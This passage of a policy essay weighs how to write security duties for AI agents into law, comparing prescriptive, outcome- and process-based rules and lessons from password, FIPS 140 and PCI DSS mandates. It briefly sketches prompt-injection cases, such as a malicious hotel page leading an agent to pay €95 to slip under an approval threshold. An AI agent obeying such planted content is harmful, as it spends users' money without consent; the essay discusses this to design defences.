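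*Agent Security RFI*, a reply to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, predicts that without mature security frameworks, adoption of AI agents will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Voluntary guidance can help prevent a stall by showing cautious companies what good practice looks like. It does much less to prevent unchecked adoption, because the companies most likely to cause a breach are less interested in reading it.

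Outsiders also can't enforce voluntary guidance. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices include coordinating with affected parties, but a victim can't demand it. Every US state requires companies to notify people when thieves take certain personal data, such as Social Security numbers. The conference organiser's email about dates and venues would rarely qualify, so the organiser might never hear of the theft.

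If the organiser found out, it could sue for negligence. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The organiser would still have to prove carelessness and a measurable loss, which is difficult when the loss is a stolen email.

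## The trade-offs of writing technical requirements into law

A statute could protect the conference organiser in a way that voluntary guidance doesn't, but legislators would have to decide how precisely to describe the safeguard. A law that names a technology may still require it after it becomes obsolete, while a law that names only a goal may leave companies and inspectors arguing for years about what it means.

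### Three drafts of one duty

Suppose legislators want to stop the travel assistant from paying strangers. They could write the duty in three ways:

- **Prescriptive:** "Every payment needs the user's approval on a separate device."
- **Outcome-based:** "Unauthorised payments shall stay below one in 10,000."
- **Process-based:** "The provider shall assess and control the risk of unauthorised payments."

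| | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High: the provider knows what to build | Medium: the target is clear, but the provider learns only later whether it has met it | Low: people can disagree about what counts as control |
| Ease of checking | Easy: request a payment and withhold approval | Hard, unless there are many payments and users notice the frauds | Easy to find the assessment, hard to judge it |
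| Room for better methods | Little | Most | Plenty |
| Ease of evasion | Moderate, through the meaning of "payment" and "device" | Moderate, through the counting | High, through paperwork |

Requiring a separate device would stop the €150 deposit if the user read the screen. But it would block legitimate payments by a traveller who has only one phone, and it would forbid a protected screen on that phone even if tests showed it to be just as safe. A provider could avoid the requirement by asking the user to approve a €500 top-up of an in-app wallet, then arguing that purchases from the wallet aren't payments.

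The outcome-based draft avoids these problems but is very hard on small providers. Suppose a new provider's only customer makes 300 trips a month, with two payments per trip. By the 3/n formula, the provider needs about 30,000 payments without a fraud to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take 50 months. A single fraud would put that month's rate at about 17 times the limit. A provider that handles a million payments a month could show compliance within days. Whoever counts the payments can also lower the reported fraud rate, for example by splitting each hotel bill into ten small payments.

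The process-based draft has the same weakness as ETSI's clause on analysing threats, because a provider could comply by documenting a risk and accepting it.

EU payment law combines two of these styles. Since September 2019, it has required banks and card issuers to confirm most online payments with two separate proofs of identity, and to tie the approval to the exact amount and payee. They can skip this check for card payments of up to €100 if their fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and for payments of up to €500 if it is no higher than 0.01%. The fraud rate is a workable measure because banks process millions of payments and customers usually report the frauds they notice. These rules apply to payment companies, not to the makers of AI agents.

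### When each style works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage at which they intervene. Management-based rules control a company's planning. Technology-based rules, like the prescriptive draft, control what the company does, and performance-based rules control the results.

A regulator that can measure the harm cheaply can set a performance standard. If companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can specify the technology. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring companies to plan how to manage their own risks, because companies know those risks better than the regulator does.

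Developers build agents in very different ways and change them often, and nobody can count the emails that leak unnoticed, so a single precise rule for all agent behaviour would be hard to write. But Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can analyse the parts of a problem separately. Most agents that spend money do it through a card or a bank transfer, and a tester can see whether the money moved. Legislators can therefore write a precise rule for payments and rely more on planning duties for leaks.

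The main evidence on planning duties comes from US food safety. In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, set limits and keep records. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses. Even so, *Salmonella* in meat and poultry had fallen by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

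That fall is encouraging but doesn't prove that the planning worked. The figures don't control for other causes, and the department was also testing products against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. The state reported an 87% cut in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without a comparable programme also beat the national average.

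Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices thought reviewing every plan in their areas could take up to five more years. An AI agent could go through dozens of versions in that time.

Companies may also avoid looking for problems they would have to fix. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company thinks an analysis has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to it and a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected cost of $200,000 exceeds the expected gain of $100,000, so the company would rather skip the analysis. The travel assistant's provider could avoid red-teaming for the same reason, which is an argument for requiring a specific number of hours of testing instead of a "thorough assessment".

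### How four security mandates aged

A common objection to technical mandates is that they become obsolete. Past security rules support this objection only in part.

| Mandate | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forced password changes | A new password at regular intervals, such as every 90 days | NIST advised against the practice in 2017 and prohibited it in 2025 |
| FIPS 140 | US agencies must protect data with cryptographic software that a laboratory has tested and the government has validated | Still in force, but patched software can wait a long time for validation |
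| UK ban on universal default passwords | Since 29 April 2024, a password must be unique to each product or set by the user | Still in force, with the first official review due by April 2029 |
| PCI DSS | Detailed security measures for businesses that handle payment cards | Revised many times since 2004, with an alternative route to compliance since 2022 |

Forced password changes were a mistake. NIST explains that people who expect to change a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, then change it predictably, such as by increasing a number. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested how predictable these changes were, using old passwords from about 7,700 university accounts. Given one password, their software could guess its replacement within seconds in 41% of cases.

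NIST's 2017 guidelines recommended against regular password changes unless there was evidence of theft. NIST's latest *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) turned this recommendation into a prohibition. PCI DSS kept its 90-day rule until 2022, and still offers it as one of two options where a password is the only check on a user. The rule was easy to audit, which may help explain why it lasted 12 years after the experiment.

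**FIPS 140** is a sensible requirement with a slow approval process. A validation certificate covers only the exact version tested, so a company that fixes a security flaw no longer has validated software. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026) strongly recommends installing the patch anyway and then seeking a faster revalidation. Agencies must also patch, so they sometimes can't meet both requirements. In its policy on cryptographic modules, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers unvalidated patched software to validated software with known flaws.

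The queue has also been hard to shorten. In October 2025, Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, reported 236 products in official review, an estimated 15 staff across the programme, and plans to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. By July 2026, 285 products were in review and another 234 were in laboratory testing (FedRAMP, 2026). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. If an agent provider released a new version every month under such a system, its certificate would be 18 to 30 versions out of date when it was issued.

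The UK's password ban looks more durable because it doesn't prescribe how to generate passwords, so methods can improve without an amendment. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) rule out obvious shortcuts, such as "password1" followed by "password2", and otherwise refer to "good industry practice", meaning the care expected of a skilled cryptographer. A tester can start by buying two units and comparing their passwords. The ban also addresses a weakness that attackers were already exploiting. The consumer group Which? counted 2,684 attempts in one week to guess weak passwords on five devices, EM360Tech reported.

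The ban is less than three years old, and no official evaluation has yet examined whether attacks have fallen. The regulations also exclude cryptographic keys and API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to each other. If a legislator reused the clause in a law on agents, every copy of the travel assistant could legally share one API key.

PCI DSS has lasted, but it was slow to ban WEP, an early method of encrypting wireless networks. Researchers broke WEP in 2001, yet shops could use it under PCI DSS until 30 June 2010. Later versions of the standard require "strong cryptography" and leave the details to supporting documents, which are easier to change.

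Four cases can't prove a general rule, but their differences are informative. The password ban targets a condition that attackers were exploiting and lets companies choose the remedy. Forced password changes imposed a routine before anyone had measured its effect. Compliance with both was easy to check, so ease of checking doesn't guarantee that a requirement is worth having. The problem with FIPS 140 is that companies need a new approval for each version.

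For the travel assistant, the rule "no money goes to a payee the user hasn't approved" is closest to the password ban. The separate-device rule is more like PCI DSS's tolerance of WEP, because its value depends on how one technology compares with others when the rule is written.

### Who writes the detail

Legislators rarely know enough to design a test for an approval screen, but engineers on a standards committee do, and they can revise the test without waiting for parliament.

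In Europe, though, standards bodies aren't especially fast. They currently take an average of six years to produce a standard, about twice as long as the AI Act took from proposal to adoption. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard supporting that law appeared on 18 November 2026, almost two years after the law entered into force.

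The experts who write a standard often work for the companies that will have to follow it. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee responsible for AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Their knowledge is useful, but they stand to gain from clauses that their own products already meet. A small company may not be able to spare an engineer for years of meetings. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three European groups that represent small firms call for a stronger role in the process.

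Another problem is that people may have to pay to read rules that affect them. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Kanevskaia's case note *Is it really all about the money?* calls the decision a landmark.

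CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the standards remain under copyright after the judgment, so standards bodies can continue to sell them. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that under the Court's rulings standards should be "public, free, and accessible". The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that published highlights of the hearing, also lists carrying out those rulings among the aims of the planned reform. The judgment doesn't give providers free access to the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, because that draft is not yet harmonised.

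ETSI already publishes its standards for free. It depends more on fees from its members, many of which are companies, so free access doesn't solve the problem of industry influence. Public funding could address both the cost of access and industry influence, but taxpayers would pay for it.

Accountability is the hardest problem to fix. Voters can remove a legislator who accepts too much fraud, but they can't remove a committee member who writes "where appropriate" into a clause. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The consumer group ANEC argues that standards should be "a technical tool that follows political decisions" and wants the Commission to keep final responsibility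 for checking them against EU law (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

ANEC's principle suggests a reasonable way to separate political questions from technical ones. Whether users must approve every new payee is a political question because it sets their convenience against other people's losses, while how to test an approval screen is a technical one. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission's proposed reform would speed up the technical work by letting more organisations contribute and by accepting unfinished standards as support for conformity. Unfinished standards would help providers who now have nothing to follow, but the public would have less time to object.

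The Commission can also write the detailed technical requirements itself, as common specifications. This makes the Commission, as the executive partner of an elected parliament, answerable for the text, but Kommerskollegium warns that copyright questions remain unresolved for common specifications too.

### Costs and side effects

If a certificate cost $200,000, as those for cryptographic products do, a provider with annual sales of $1 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on it. A simple test of an approval screen should cost far less. Open-source developers may have no revenue. Even if the law exempts them, somebody will have to produce the documents and test results that a company needs when it builds a product on their code.

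Companies can also pass an assessment without staying secure. The US retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, and later that year thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined had maintained full compliance in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. These cases suggest that an annual assessment mostly shows how a company behaves when it expects to be inspected, although the PCI DSS requirements might still have prevented many other thefts.

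Any rule that requires a specific architecture risks locking providers into it. If a law had required CaMeL in 2025, providers could not have switched to the newer and more useful Randori. The mandate would also have reduced the incentive to invent Randori, because nobody could have sold it.

A uniform defence gives attackers one target to study, which matters more for some defences than for others. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A payment block meets this requirement, because knowing how it works doesn't help a thief approve a payment. A mandatory injection detector would not, because attackers who found a way past it could use the same attack on every product.

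Published thresholds are also easy to evade. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split their money into smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made splitting deposits to avoid the reports a crime. If a law required approval only for an agent's payments above €100, an attacker could use a malicious hotel page to request €95 and avoid the approval step.

National rules can also conflict. Even within the United States, federal agencies must not require regular password changes, while a shop that relies on passwords alone must require them every 90 days or monitor its accounts continuously. The differences could be larger for agents. If China's mandatory standard copied the software association's ban on payments by agents, the travel assistant's provider would need a separate version for China, with its own tests and updates.

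In December 2025, the UK began accepting certain labels from Japan and Singapore as evidence that connected devices comply with its security requirements. Companies with these labels can avoid a second assessment, but the UK then depends on the quality of the foreign schemes.

### Drafting remedies and what they cost

Legislators can put the required result in the statute and the technical detail in an annex that a minister or regulator may change. The UK's password rules work roughly like this, as regulations under a broader act. The amendment that added Singapore's scheme to those regulations came about eight months after the version of the scheme it refers to. An annex gets less scrutiny, since few legislators will read an amendment to it. Regulators can also forget to update it. The UK regulations still refer to the June 2020 edition of ETSI's consumer device standard, although ETSI published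 a new edition in 2024.

**Fixed review dates** ensure that someone checks whether a rule still works. The UK's five-year interval is too long for agents, but if each complete redraft followed China's 18-month schedule, the next would have to begin almost as soon as the last one ended. An annual review of the annex alone seems more realistic. But each review takes staff time, and providers may delay investment if they expect the rules to change.

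An expiry date is riskier than a review date. On 21 September 2026, all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, moved to "historical" status. Two months earlier, FedRAMP had counted more than 500 replacements still in progress. Providers without a new certificate could keep using the old software or switch early to software that was not fully validated. FedRAMP told them to track either choice as a risk.

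**Equivalence clauses** let a company use a different method if it is at least as safe. Under US food regulators' guidance on hazard plans, a processor may depart from the recommended measures if it shows scientifically that its own are adequate. Since 2022, PCI DSS has allowed a "customised approach", which requires an extra risk analysis and tests designed by the assessor. Businesses that assess themselves can't use it, so it mainly benefits companies that can pay for outside experts. A regulator could spread the benefit by publishing each method it accepts, so that other companies needn't prove the same thing again, though the first company would lose some of its advantage.

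**Risk-based tiers** reserve expensive requirements for dangerous products. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers MAY, SHOULD or MUST use validated cryptography, depending on their certification class. This saves low-risk providers money, but regulators have to enforce the boundaries between tiers, and companies will design products to fall just below them.

**Safe harbours** protect companies that follow a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's. When the framework changes, they have a year to conform to the new version. Safe harbours encourage adoption without a mandate and give small companies some certainty. But they make it harder for victims to recover their losses. If the travel assistant's provider met a weak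 standard, the conference organiser could lose even the difficult negligence claim available today. A fairer version would protect the provider from fines while leaving it liable for compensation.

These remedies work better together. A law for the travel assistant could divide the payment duty like this.

| Part of the law | Possible text | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An agent shall not send money to a payee unless the user has approved the payee and the amount. | The legislature |
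| Exception for small sums | Payments of up to €30 need no approval until they total €100. | The regulator, after consultation |
| Annex | Approval on a separate device, or on a screen that the model can neither alter nor operate, satisfies the duty if it passes the 100-request test. | The regulator, after consultation |
| Equivalence clause | Any other method that passes the same test in an independent laboratory also satisfies the duty. The regulator shall publish the method. | The legislature |
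| Review | Each year the regulator shall publish the number of reported frauds and decide whether to change the annex. | The legislature |

The €100 cap on the total stops an attacker from taking €30 again and again. The test covers the approval software, so replacing the model wouldn't require a new certificate. An attacker could still steal up to €100 from each user, and legislators would have to defend that figure in public.
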